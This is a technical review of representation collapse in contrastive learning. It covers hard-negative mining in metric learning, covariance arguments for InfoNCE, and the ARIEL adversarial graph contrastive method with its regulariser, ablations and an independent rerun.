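Suppose that each input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which could stand for membership of one of two groups. The hard view x′ equals −x with probability q and x otherwise, so with probability q it makes an input look like a member of the other group. Both views average zero, and their covariance is

E[x·x′] = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

For an encoder with a single weight w and many negatives, the loss near collapse is therefore about ln(K+1) − (1 − 2q)w². If q is below 0.5, a small nonzero weight lowers the loss, and w grows at a rate proportional to 1 − 2q. Tenfold growth takes five times as long at q = 0.4 as with no flips (q = 0), and fifty times as long at q = 0.49. At q = 0.5 the w² term vanishes, so this approximation gives no push in either direction. Above 0.5, a small weight shrinks towards zero and the encoder collapses.

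This example is simple enough to solve for weights of any size. Two embeddings either coincide or lie 2w apart, so with many negatives the difference between the loss and its chance level is

2qw² + ln[ (1 + exp(−2w²))/2 ]

For q below 0.5, the minimum is at w² = ½ ln[(1 − q)/q], which is 1.10 at q = 0.1 and 0.20 at q = 0.4. The loss there is below chance by 0.368 at q = 0.1 and 0.020 at q = 0.4, which equals the mutual information between the two views. For q of 0.5 or more, the loss never falls below chance, so the collapsed state is the best solution. A deeper network would not help, because x has only two values and the loss depends only on how far apart the encoder places them.

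Shared information does not prevent collapse, as in the extreme case x′ = −x, where q = 1. A view with q = 0.9 shares as much information with the original as one with q = 0.1, but the encoder can learn only from the view with q = 0.1.

### Mixing a hard view with an ordinary one

Methods that use adversarial views usually also keep an ordinary pair. ARIEL adds the contrastive loss on the hard view, weighted by ε₁, to the ordinary loss. Near collapse, the net covariance along a direction is therefore that of the ordinary pair plus ε₁ times that of the hard pair.

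If an ordinary pair has covariance 0.3 and a hard pair has covariance −0.4 (a flip rate of 0.7), the net covariance is 0.3 − 0.4ε₁, which reaches zero at ε₁ = 0.75.

| Weight ε₁ | Net covariance | Time to leave collapse, relative to the ordinary pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0 | Never |
| 1 | −0.10 | Never, as small weights shrink |

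The slowdown starts well before the tipping point. A run at ε₁ = 0.7 is formally safe, but over a few epochs it would look much like a run at 0.75.

With several features, each direction has its own threshold for ε₁. If a second feature has covariances of 0.8 and −0.4, its net value at ε₁ = 1 is still 0.4, so the encoder learns the second feature and loses the first, which is dimensional collapse. Complete collapse occurs only if the hard view outweighs the ordinary pair in every feature the encoder could quickly learn.

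This is a simplified model, and no experiment on ARIEL has tested it. It assumes a linear encoder, similarities based on squared distance, and fixed covariances, whereas a real adversary changes its attack as the encoder changes. The threshold of 0.75 follows from the chosen covariances and is not a recommended setting for any method.

### Why chosen changes can reverse the sign

Write the second view as x′ = x + δ, where δ is the change. Along any direction,

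Cov(x, x′) = Var(x) + Cov(x, δ)

If δ is independent noise, the last term is zero and the covariance equals the variance of the data. This is why Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise cancels out of plain InfoNCE. If δ depends on x, the last term can be negative, but it cannot go below −sd(x)·sd(δ), where sd is the standard deviation. The covariance can therefore become negative only if δ varies at least as widely as the data along that direction.

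An adversary with access to the encoder can efficiently find input changes that shift the embeddings. Near collapse, it raises the loss most by moving each embedding towards the batch average and, if it can, past it. This lowers high embedding values and raises low ones, whereas independent noise shifts values regardless of where they start.

Selecting among random views can have the same effect. Suppose the data and the noise are both Gaussian, and for each input a procedure keeps whichever of four noisy views lowers the covariance most. The lowest of four standard Gaussian draws averages −1.03, so the covariance turns negative once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 1.2 times that of the data.

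Changing embeddings directly does not carry the same risk. Robinson and colleagues proposed training with an adversary that shifts the embeddings of the positive and the negatives by up to a distance ε. The worst shift moves the positive directly away from the anchor and each negative directly towards it. For embeddings of length one, this lowers the positive's similarity to the anchor by ε and raises each negative's by ε, whatever the encoder has learned. Near collapse, the factor K/(K+1) in front of the gap between positive and negative similarities becomes K/(K + exp(−2ε/τ)), which is slightly larger. The loss is higher, but the encoder can escape collapse as easily as before, because a constant shift cannot reverse the order of the inputs.

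### An untrained encoder is easier to attack

The size of attack needed to reverse the sign depends on how widely the embeddings vary. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, the first with variance 25 and the other 99 with variance 0.01 each. The adversary may move an input by a distance of 2, less than half the typical distance of 5.1 between an input and the average.

An untrained encoder might give every number the same weight, 0.1. Its embedding then has a variance of 0.26 and an average distance from its mean of 0.41. The adversary can shift the embedding by 2, so the covariance between the embeddings of the two views is 0.26 − 2 × 0.41, or about −0.55. An encoder that already uses only the first number has an embedding variance of 25 and an average distance from the mean of 3.99, so the same attack leaves a covariance of 25 − 2 × 3.99, or about 17.

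The same attack is therefore harmless to a trained encoder but pushes an untrained one into collapse. Training doesn't easily get the untrained encoder out, because the gradient reduces the weight on the first number much faster than the other weights. The attack moves every high embedding down and every low one up, so the two views disagree most on the most useful feature.

Ferreira and colleagues' experiments with crops give some evidence on timing. They rejected any pair whose overlap was above a limit, rather than selecting pairs by their loss, and changed the limit gradually over 100 epochs. Overlap is the shared area of the two crops divided by the total area they cover.

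| Limit on overlap, start to end of training | Change in SimSiam's linear-probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.55 |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | −33.95 |
| 1.0 to 0.1 | +0.07 |

The last two schedules both include a limit of 0.1, at which the crops barely overlap. SimSiam lost 34 points from 68.20% when training started at that limit, but ending there did no harm. Each figure is an average over two runs, and the loss is about what one normal run and one totally collapsed run would give. Ferreira and colleagues report a higher risk of collapse when the starting limit is too low. SimSiam has no negatives, so the covariance criterion for InfoNCE does not apply to it directly. DINO, another method without negatives, lost only 1.5 points under the same schedule, so the effect of a hard start also depends on the method.

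### The hardest negatives in face recognition

Early collapse first drew attention in metric learning, where a network uses labels to place images of the same person or product close together. The standard loss there is the triplet loss. It takes an anchor a, a positive p with the same label and a negative n with a different label, and computes

L = max(0, D²(a,p) − D²(a,n) + α)

where D is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by the margin.

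Most triplets quickly reach zero loss and stop contributing to training, so engineers select difficult ones. In *FaceNet*, Google's face-recognition system, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used batches of about 1,800 faces, with around 40 of each person. They avoided searching the whole dataset for the hardest examples, partly because mislabelled and poor-quality photographs would dominate the selection. They also warned that choosing the hardest negatives can collapse the model early in training, which they write as f(x) = 0. Since their embeddings have length one, this can only describe the output before normalisation.

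Their remedy was the semi-hard rule, which selects negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. They present both the warning and the remedy as practical experience and do not report measurements of a collapsed run.

The loss formula explains why the rule should work. If all embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of α, which was 0.2 in FaceNet. A triplet with a squared distance of 1.0 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative has a loss of 0.5, so shrinking all distances to zero lowers its loss. With a semi-hard negative at 1.1, the loss is 0.1, and shrinking all distances to zero raises it. The same is true of every semi-hard triplet, because its loss is always below α.

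The same reasoning applies to InfoNCE. The covariance criterion assumes that negatives are independent of the anchor, which fails when they are selected for being close to it. The positive then has to be closer to the anchor than the nearest of many candidate negatives. Until it is, the loss is above chance level, so pulling all the embeddings together reduces it.

Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017) note in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* that when points are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with d large, the distances between them cluster around √2 with a variance of about 1/(2d). In 128 dimensions that is a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the nearest of 126 random negatives is at about 1.25. Before training, two photographs of the same person may be almost as far apart as photographs of two strangers, at about 1.41. For most anchors, the hardest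 negative would then be closer than the positive. The danger of collapse passes once positives are reliably closer than 1.25. Two crops of one photograph start much closer together than that, which may be why hard negatives are more dangerous in metric learning than in SimCLR-style training.

### Weak and noisy repulsion

Wu and colleagues gave two more reasons for the collapse. One is the squared distance in the triplet loss, which makes the force on each positive or negative proportional to its distance from the anchor. If the positive is at distance 1.0 and the negative at 0.1, the pull on the positive is ten times as strong as the push on the negative. Hard triplets have distant positives and close negatives, so the pull outweighs the push and the points gradually gather in one place. Using plain distance instead of squared distance makes the two forces equally strong.

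The other reason is noise. Each negative is pushed along the line from the anchor to it, and training adds noise to the positions of both. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 128 dimensions, its total length is about 0.57. For a negative at distance 1.41 from the anchor, the noisy direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the true one. For a negative at distance 0.2, the cosine is 0.33, and the push is mostly random. Wu and colleagues simulated this effect and concluded that the gradients from the hardest negatives are too noisy to separate two examples.

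These two problems partly trade off. Squared distance weakens both the push on a close negative and the noise in that push, while plain distance gives the push full strength in a largely random direction. Because the noise has no preferred direction, it can't gather points together by itself and can only weaken the repulsion that should balance the attraction.

Wu and colleagues sampled negatives evenly across the range of distances to avoid extremes, and used a cap to limit the noisiest negatives. They trained a ResNet-50 with 128-dimensional embeddings from scratch on Stanford Online Products, about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 products. The table gives recall at 1, the percentage of test photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same product.

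| Loss | Semi-hard negatives | Negatives spread over distances |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet, squared distance | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distance | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Their margin loss | 61.0 | 61.7 |

Plain distance helped only when the sample included some very close negatives, which fits the paper's account of the forces. But the comparison has no run with the hardest negatives, so it shows that the paper's sampling works better than the semi-hard rule, but not what caused the collapse that both avoid.

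### Hard within a batch

*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) provides the most direct comparison of how hard the selected examples should be. The task is to recognise the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. Each batch contains four images of each of 32 people, and the "batch hard" loss pairs every anchor with its farthest positive and nearest negative in the batch. Hermans et al. regard these triplets as moderate because each negative is the hardest of only 124 candidates. They compared this loss with random triplets and with offline hard mining, which periodically embeds a large part of the dataset to find the hardest triplets.

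A network of 5 million parameters was trained from scratch on 475 people from the MARS dataset and tested on 150 others. The scores are mean average precision, a percentage that is higher when correct matches rank nearer the top.

| Margin | Random triplets | Offline hard mining | Batch hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.80 | 16.6 (stuck) | 65.09 |
| 0.2 | 41.71 | 61.40 | 65.27 |
| 0.5 | 43.51 | 32.0 (stuck) | 65.12 |
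| 1.0 | 43.61 | 41.45 | 63.78 |
| Soft | 48.40 | 46.63 | 65.77 |

Training with offline mining got stuck at two margins and worked well at one, while training with batch hard was stable at all of them. The training log for the stuck run at margin 0.1 shows that the embeddings collapsed and never recovered. Hermans and colleagues attribute collapse to a large margin combined with a small initial spread. But offline mining failed at 0.1 and not at 0.2, so the margin can't be the whole explanation.

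Hermans and colleagues also found in their logs that contraction is a normal part of training. At first, all embeddings move towards their common centre, where they have to pass each other to reach the right groups. The groups then move apart. In a very small network trained with batch hard, distances fell sharply over the first few hundred updates and stayed small for some time before the embeddings spread out again. They saw runs get stuck in this packed state permanently only with weak networks or offline mining.

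This agrees with the loss formula, which predicts that hard triplets initially favour contraction. It also adds the effect of learning, which the formula leaves out. If the network learns a useful feature while its embeddings are still converging, the nearest negatives change and the force reverses before the collapse is complete. Whether a run collapses therefore depends on how quickly the network learns to separate people compared with how quickly it contracts.

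Hermans and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that squared distance made collapse more likely than plain distance, though they did not compare the two side by side. The gradient of squared distance shrinks as the embeddings converge, so a network whose embeddings are already close together barely changes. The gradient of plain distance keeps its full strength and continues to rearrange the embeddings. Batch hard is still used, for instance in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026).

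### Why the negative follows the anchor

A gradient step on a hard triplet can pull the negative closer to the anchor instead of pushing it away. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, traced this to two causes, using InfoNCE with one negative and τ = 1 as the loss.

The first effect is normalisation. The gradient pushes the negative in the direction opposite the anchor's embedding. If the two embeddings nearly coincide on the sphere, that direction points almost straight through the sphere, and rescaling to length one cancels most of the movement. They call the second effect entanglement. Training changes the network's weights, not individual embeddings, and a change of weights tends to move nearby embeddings in the same way. If the anchor moves towards a distant positive, a nearby negative tends to move with it.

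Their model of entanglement adds to each similarity's change a fraction of the other's. The fraction is p × S(a,p) × S(a,n), where S is cosine similarity and p sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that the positive has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and the negative 0.95, and that the two lie in unrelated directions from it. From their update rule, a small step of size β raises the positive's similarity by 2β(1 − 0.5²) = 1.5β and lowers the negative's by 2β(1 − 0.95²) = 0.195β. With p = 1, the fraction is 0.475, and the negative's similarity changes by

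−0.195β + 0.475 × 1.5β = +0.52β

The negative moves closer to the anchor, as it does for any p above about 0.27. If the negative's similarity to the anchor is 0.2, the push away from the anchor is 1.92β and entanglement cancels only 0.15β of it. Training therefore handles the hardest triplets worst, driving the anchor's similarities to both the positive and the negative towards 1.

To check this prediction, Xuan and colleagues tracked the hard triplets in a batch, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and batches of 128 images, two per class. When they trained on the hardest negatives, the triplets moved to the point where both similarities are 1 within the first 12 iterations. The runs that collapsed used datasets of birds, cars and hotel rooms, where a large share of the triplets were hard at the start. This also fits the simpler explanation, because the more often the nearest negative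 is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the more the loss favours contraction. Semi-hard selection avoided the collapse but barely separated the hard pairs, because it never trains on them.

Xuan and colleagues then changed the loss so that, whenever the negative is closer than the positive, training ignores the positive and only pushes the negative away. With this change, training on the hardest negatives no longer collapsed, and it gave better retrieval than semi-hard selection on all five datasets:

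| Dataset | Recall at 1, semi-hard | Recall at 1, modified loss with hardest negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels-50K | 18.78 | 29.24 |
| Cars (CAR196) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Online Products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| In-shop Clothes | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The fix strongly suggests that the pull towards the positive causes the collapse, but it does not establish that entanglement is the reason. The modified loss on a hard triplet is highest when the anchor and negative embeddings coincide, so contraction no longer lowers it, with or without entanglement. In practice, both explanations imply that hard negatives become dangerous when training also pulls the anchor towards a positive that is farther away.

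### Moderately hard negatives can help

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, studied a milder form of selection that only makes close negatives more likely to appear. A common version multiplies the probability of drawing a negative with similarity s by exp(βs), where β sets the hardness. They prove that this sampling never lowers a given encoder's loss. They also prove that, when the data are labelled, the classes are equally common and the embeddings have length at most one, the best possible solution is the same with or without it. In that solution, each class occupies a single point and the points are as far apart as possible.

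This ideal solution is confusingly called neural collapse. It separates the classes perfectly but uses only C − 1 dimensions for C classes. With ten classes and 128-dimensional embeddings, the ideal solution would have an effective rank of about nine, so a low rank is not always a fault when training uses labels.

In practice, training often failed to reach this ideal arrangement. With random initial weights and the Adam optimiser, ordinary supervised contrastive learning gave class averages that lay in only a few dimensions. Adding suitably hard negatives and normalising the embeddings allowed training to reach the ideal arrangement. Jiang and colleagues saw similar effects without labels, and the pattern held across several datasets and batch sizes. Hard negatives can therefore prevent dimensional collapse, although the hardest ones can cause complete collapse.

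An expansion of the loss near the collapsed state suggests why the degree of selection matters so much. Suppose the negatives' similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the positive's similarity is 0.05 above their average. Sampling with β = 10 raises the average similarity of the negatives by about β times the variance, or 0.1, and picking the hardest of 100 negatives raises it by about 0.25. Both increases exceed the positive's lead, so contracting the embeddings initially lowers the loss.

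If all the differences shrink tenfold, the positive's lead is 0.005, and the hardest of 100 negatives still exceeds it with an advantage of 0.025. Under the milder sampling, the advantage falls a hundredfold, to 0.001, because a nearly collapsed encoder gives all negatives nearly the same similarity and therefore nearly the same chance of selection. Contraction then stops lowering the loss before the collapse is complete. Under the hardest-negative rule, contraction keeps lowering the loss because the rule picks the closest candidate no matter how small the differences are.

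Without labels, harder sampling also pushes apart examples of the same underlying class, because some of the negatives closest to the anchor belong to its class. This works against the grouping that a linear probe needs. Jiang and colleagues note that the best arrangement of representations then depends on the hardness level and generally differs from the one for ordinary sampling. They leave its exact form as an open problem.

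## Adversarial graph contrastive learning and its early collapse

Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022) introduced ARIEL, a method for learning embeddings of a graph's nodes, in *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization*. They extended it to whole graphs in a longer journal version, *ARIEL* (2023). ARIEL adds an adversarial view to the two usual random ones, and a penalty to prevent the early collapse that this view can cause.

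### Graphs and graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the graphs used here, each node also has a list of numbers called its features. Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes, 5,429 citations as edges and 1,433 features per paper. In Amazon-Photo, the 7,650 nodes are products with 745 features each, and an edge joins two products that customers often buy together. The usual task is to sort the nodes into classes, seven for Cora and eight for Amazon-Photo.

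ARIEL's encoder for nodes is a two-layer graph convolutional network. In each layer, a node's new vector is a weighted sum of its own vector and those of its neighbours, multiplied by a matrix of trained weights and passed through a nonlinear function σ:

H = σ( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

X holds the node features, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and the normalised adjacency matrix holds the mixing weights. The mixing weight between connected nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is node i's number of edges plus one. After two layers, a node's embedding depends on all nodes up to two edges away.

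This mixing makes connected nodes more alike. Two nodes joined only to each other both get the average of their two feature lists, so their embeddings are identical whatever the weights. But the contrastive loss treats them as a negative pair.

ARIEL builds on GRACE, a 2020 method that applies the SimCLR recipe to nodes. GRACE makes two views of a graph by randomly deleting edges and setting some features to zero. A node's negatives are all the other nodes in both views. Feng and colleagues suspected that such random views are too easy. They trained encoders with the contrastive loss, then repeatedly removed 3% of the graph's remaining edges and features. After 30 rounds, with 40% of both left, the average similarity between a node's embedding and its original embedding was below 0.5 on Amazon-Photo. After 60 rounds, with 16% left, it was below 0.2 on both Amazon-Photo and the larger Amazon-Computers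 graph.

Feng and colleagues concluded that ordinary training leaves the encoder fragile. The test only weakly supports this, because a graph that has lost 84% of its edges and features is very different from the original. The spread between nodes is stronger evidence. From round 30 onwards, the similarities had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some nodes were far more sensitive than others.

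*Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) presented an earlier method that trains on adversarial graph views. It reported better robustness in preliminary experiments, but the complete training took about ten times as long. ARIEL avoids most of this extra time by working on small pieces of the graph.

### One training step

Each step begins by picking 500 nodes at random and keeping only the edges between them, so the samples are sparse. A sample from Amazon-Photo keeps about 508 of the 119,081 edges, and the average number of neighbours falls from 31 to 2. A sample from Coauthor-Physics, a network of 34,493 researchers, has about 52 edges. Most of its nodes have no neighbours, so the encoder trains almost entirely on each node's own features.

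With sampling, a step on Coauthor-Physics takes 0.082 seconds, compared with 0.875 for GRACE on the full graph, and memory use falls from about 30 gigabytes to under 8. Feng and colleagues point out that sampling would speed up other methods too. Sampling also sets the number of negatives. Each embedding has one positive and 998 negatives, so the chance-level loss is ln 999, or 6.91.

The next step is to make two random views of the sample, G₁ and G₂, as in GRACE. A third view, G_adv, starts from the unaltered sample. Five steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack, then change it to maximise the contrastive loss between G₁ and G_adv. Each step moves along the gradient of the loss and then brings the result back within a fixed limit.

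Each step of the attack on the features adds or subtracts a fixed amount β, depending on the sign of the gradient, and no feature may end up more than 0.5 from its original value. Feng and colleagues chose β for each dataset from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 by accuracy on held-out nodes. If the search starts from the unaltered features, five steps of 0.1 can just reach the limit, while five steps of 0.001 move a feature by at most 0.005. The strength of the attack therefore depends on β as much as on the limit.

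At β = 0.1, the attack is strong. The limit applies to each feature separately, so an attack can change all 745 features of an Amazon-Photo node by 0.5. That moves the node by 0.5 × √745, or 13.6. If all features are zeros and ones, two nodes can be at most √745, or 27.3, apart.

Edges need different treatment because an edge either exists or doesn't. The search gives every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, which means adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one. These probabilities may add up to at most 10% of the number of edges. When a step exceeds this budget, the method subtracts the same amount from every probability and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the amount chosen so that the total meets the budget. At the end, it flips each pair at random with its probability. In a typical Amazon-Photo sample, this allows about 51 changes among 124,750 possible pairs.

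Gradient descent then updates the encoder to lower

L = L_con(G₁, G₂) + ε₁ L_con(G₁, G_adv) + ε₂ L_I

The first term is GRACE's loss, the second applies the same loss to the adversarial view, and L_I is the information regulariser. Feng and colleagues chose the weights ε₁ and ε₂ for each dataset from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

The method multiplies the weight ε₁ by 1.1 every 20 epochs, so ε₁ doubles about every 145 epochs and is 117 times its initial value after 1,000. The algorithm does not cap ε₁, so late in a long run the loss depends almost entirely on the adversarial pair.

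This schedule delays the greatest difficulty until the encoder can better resist it, but the weight is at least 0.5 from the first step. The limits on the attack are the same at the first step as at the last, so an untrained encoder faces the full attack. The collapse that Feng and colleagues report came early in training, when ε₁ was still close to its lowest value.

### The information regulariser

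Feng and colleagues describe the collapse as training that settles early in a bad region of the weights, where the model gives a heavily altered sample a higher probability than a mildly altered one. Their remedy is based on the idea that two independently altered versions of a node should not have more in common with each other than each has with the original. They derive this from a theorem of information theory, though the derivation may not hold.

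Let H be a node's embedding in the unaltered sample, H₁ and H₂ its embeddings in the two random views, and θ the cosine similarity after the projection head. For each node, the method computes

d = 2θ(H₁, H₂) − θ(H₁, H) − θ(H₂, H)

The regulariser L_I is the average of max(d, 0) over all nodes. It penalises a node only if its two views are more similar to each other than they are, on average, to the original.

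If the two views have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the original, then d = 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, and the node adds 0.5 to the sum. The gradient pushes the views apart and pulls each towards the original. If the views have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, d = 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, and the node adds nothing. When the encoder has collapsed completely, all three similarities are 1, so d = 0 and the node again adds nothing.

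In the version for nodes, the regulariser compares the original with the two random views and leaves out the adversarial view, even though that view causes the collapse. In the version for whole graphs, it compares the original, one random view and the adversarial view.

The version for whole graphs treats a batch of graphs as one large graph in which each small graph acts as a single node. It uses a different type of network, with three layers, and a milder attack that can change up to 5% of the edges and move each feature by up to 0.04. The weight ε₁ stays constant. Both limits apply to the whole batch, so the attack could make all its edge changes in one graph, though Feng and colleagues did not see this happen.

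### Accuracy on clean and attacked graphs

Feng and colleagues trained a linear probe on the frozen embeddings with 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation, and tested on the rest. They also tested on graphs they had damaged by hiding 20% of the features at random and then changing 20% of the edges with Metattack, which alters a graph before training starts. For graphs with more than 5,000 nodes, they attacked a random 5,000-node subgraph, so the clean and attacked results are not directly comparable in most rows of the table. The table gives the percentage of test nodes classified correctly.

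| Dataset | GRACE, clean | ARIEL, clean | GRACE, attacked | ARIEL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.40 | 84.28 | 78.55 | 80.33 |
| CiteSeer | 69.47 | 72.74 | 63.17 | 69.13 |
| Amazon-Computers | 87.77 | 91.13 | 84.74 | 88.61 |
| Amazon-Photo | 92.62 | 94.01 | 91.26 | 92.99 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.06 | 93.83 | 80.61 | 84.43 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 95.64 | 95.98 | 85.71 | 89.09 |
| Facebook | 88.95 | 90.20 | 71.97 | 71.15 |
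| LastFM Asia | 79.52 | 84.04 | 69.39 | 73.94 |

ARIEL beat GRACE on all eight clean graphs and on seven of the eight attacked ones. MVGRL, which contrasts a node's neighbourhood with a more spread-out version of the graph, was slightly better than ARIEL on clean Cora (84.39%) and clean Facebook (90.60%). Under attack, ARIEL's lead over the next-best method grew from 0.6 to 3.8 points on CiteSeer and from 2.1 to 3.6 on Amazon-Computers. For whole graphs, ARIEL beat GraphCL, the method it builds on, by 0.5 to 2.5 points on four datasets of molecules and proteins.

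These scores are weak evidence of how reliably training succeeds. For each method and dataset, Feng and colleagues trained with six random seeds, kept the best run and averaged its accuracy over 20 random splits of the nodes. Their error margins therefore reflect variation between splits, not between training runs. If half of all runs collapsed, all six would collapse only 1 time in 64, so the table would almost always look the same as if none had.

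The results under attack also depend on the choice of attack. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) argued in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* that ready-made attacks such as Metattack can overstate robustness because they are not aimed at the model under test. They attacked several trained graph contrastive models directly, changing 5% of the edges. They did not test ARIEL, but they did test AD-GCL, which also trains on adversarial views and makes them with a small network that learns which edges to delete.

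When Guerranti and colleagues attacked networks after training, AD-GCL lost 64% of its accuracy on the PROTEINS dataset, while an ordinary supervised graph network lost 8%. On NCI1, a dataset of molecules, AD-GCL lost 80% and the supervised network lost 55%. On DD, a second protein dataset, AD-GCL lost less than the supervised network, 62% compared with 88%. Training on adversarial views therefore does not guarantee robustness to a different attack. These results don't contradict ARIEL's, which came from tests with Metattack, an attack that damages the graph before training. They do show that testing with a single attack gives only narrow evidence of robustness.

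### The evidence for early collapse

The main evidence that the regulariser prevents collapse is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method. Feng and colleagues chose Amazon-Photo because collapse was frequent there, took their best run, and varied ε₂ from 0 to 2 with everything else fixed. At ε₂ = 0, which removes the regulariser, the model could collapse without learning anything. At the positive values they tried, it trained normally. Their plots of the ordinary contrastive loss for ε₂ = 0 and ε₂ = 1 show that training without the regulariser got stuck and never converged.

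The experiment shows that collapse can happen and that the regulariser can prevent it in at least one setting, but it covers only one dataset and starts from the best run. Feng and colleagues do not report how many seeds collapsed with and without the regulariser. They also did not measure the variance or effective rank of the embeddings, so the stuck run may have been a complete collapse, a dimensional collapse or simply a long plateau. They did not test simpler remedies, such as a smaller ε₁ at the start. The journal version repeats the ablation and does not add one for whole graphs.

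The collapse on Amazon-Photo at ε₂ = 0 in the ablation is puzzling given how they tuned the method. They first set ε₂ to 0 and chose all other settings for the best accuracy on held-out nodes, and only then chose ε₂. If one of the candidate settings had trained well on Amazon-Photo without the regulariser, this procedure would have picked it. Either nearly all the candidates collapsed on this dataset, or the same setting collapses with some seeds and not with others. A count of collapsed seeds would show which.

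Another ablation shows that the adversarial view does not always need the regulariser. On Cora and CiteSeer, a second citation network, Feng and colleagues set ε₂ to 0 and raised ε₁ from 0 to 2. Accuracy stayed around two points above that of GRACE with the same 500-node samples throughout.

They did not investigate why Amazon-Photo is different. One possible reason is the density of the samples. A 500-node sample of Amazon-Photo has about 508 edges, more than any other dataset in the 2022 paper, compared with about 324 for Amazon-Computers, 185 for Cora and 107 for CiteSeer. More edges mean a larger budget for the attack and more mixing between neighbours, which brings their embeddings closer together. But β and ε₁ may also differ between datasets, so this is only a guess.

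### ARIEL's loss near the collapsed state

The covariance criterion applies to ARIEL with one addition. Its loss uses each view as the anchor in turn and takes half the negatives from each view, so the differences in variance between the views cancel. Differences between their averages do not. Let m₁ be the average embedding in G₁ and m_adv the average in G_adv. When all similarities are nearly equal, the average gap between positive and negative similarities for the adversarial pair is

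Tr Cov(z₁, z_adv) − ¼ |m₁ − m_adv|²

The second term appears because shifting the whole adversarial view moves it away from G₁. This lowers the similarity of every positive pair and of the half of the negatives that are in the other view, but leaves the negatives within the same view about as similar as before.

An adversary can therefore reduce the gain from leaving collapse by pushing all the nodes the same way, without reversing their order. Suppose the covariance is 0.02 for the random pair and 0.01 for the adversarial pair, and the attack moves the average embedding by 0.4. The shift subtracts ¼ × 0.16 = 0.04, so the adversarial pair contributes 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The total is 0.02 − 0.03ε₁, which turns negative when ε₁ exceeds 0.67. Of ARIEL's four candidate weights, only the lowest, 0.5, is below this.

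The covariances and the shift in this example are invented, and nobody has measured them in ARIEL. But the calculation suggests a test that needs little compute. Logging the average embedding of each view and the covariance between the views over the first few epochs would show whether the adversarial pair pulls the encoder towards collapse, and in which of the two ways.

### An independent rerun

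*Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023) reran ARIEL as a baseline for its own method, SP-AGCL. Its results for ARIEL on clean graphs were mostly weaker.

| Dataset | GRACE, Feng and colleagues | ARIEL, Feng and colleagues | GRACE, In and colleagues | ARIEL, In and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.40 | 84.28 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| CiteSeer | 69.47 | 72.74 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
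| Amazon-Photo | 92.62 | 94.01 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.06 | 93.83 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

On Amazon-Computers, ARIEL reached 87.4%, compared with 91.13% in the original paper. On PubMed, which Feng and colleagues did not use, it scored several points below GRACE. The two teams split Cora and CiteSeer differently, so their results on those graphs are comparable only within each paper. Both papers split the Amazon and Coauthor graphs into training, validation and test nodes in the same proportions. Keeping the best of six seeds and using different settings may each explain part of the gap on these graphs.

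In the rerun, ARIEL's accuracy on Amazon-Photo varied by only 0.2 points, so probably none of the averaged runs had collapsed. This fits the claim that the complete method is stable, but the rerun did not include a version without the regulariser.

The rerun also found a problem unrelated to collapse. In and colleagues showed that attacks on graph contrastive models mostly connect nodes that have few neighbours and dissimilar features. Training then teaches the encoder to ignore such neighbours by giving a node the same embedding with and without them. On both graphs In and colleagues tested, a node's nearest neighbours by features and by embedding overlapped less in an adversarially trained version of GRACE than in GRACE itself.

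This loss of feature information matters most on graphs where edges tend to join unlike nodes. On six such graphs, ARIEL scored two to three points lower than GRACE on four and slightly higher on the other two. When In and colleagues added as many random false edges to Cora as it had real ones, ARIEL fell to 57.6% and GRACE to 65.1%. Under Metattack on the same graph, ARIEL kept a small lead over GRACE. Training on an adversarial view therefore protects mainly against changes similar to those in that view.

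### Adversarial views without the regulariser

SP-AGCL keeps the adversarial view and drops the information regulariser. Its loss is

L_con(G₁, G₂) + λ₁ L_con(G₁, G_adv) + λ₂ L_con(G₁, G_kNN)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and G_kNN is a new graph that joins each node to the nodes with the most similar features and ignores the original edges. On Amazon-Photo, the dataset on which ARIEL collapsed without its regulariser, SP-AGCL reached 93.3%, more than the 92.5% for ARIEL in the same experiments. On Amazon-Computers, it reached 89.1%.

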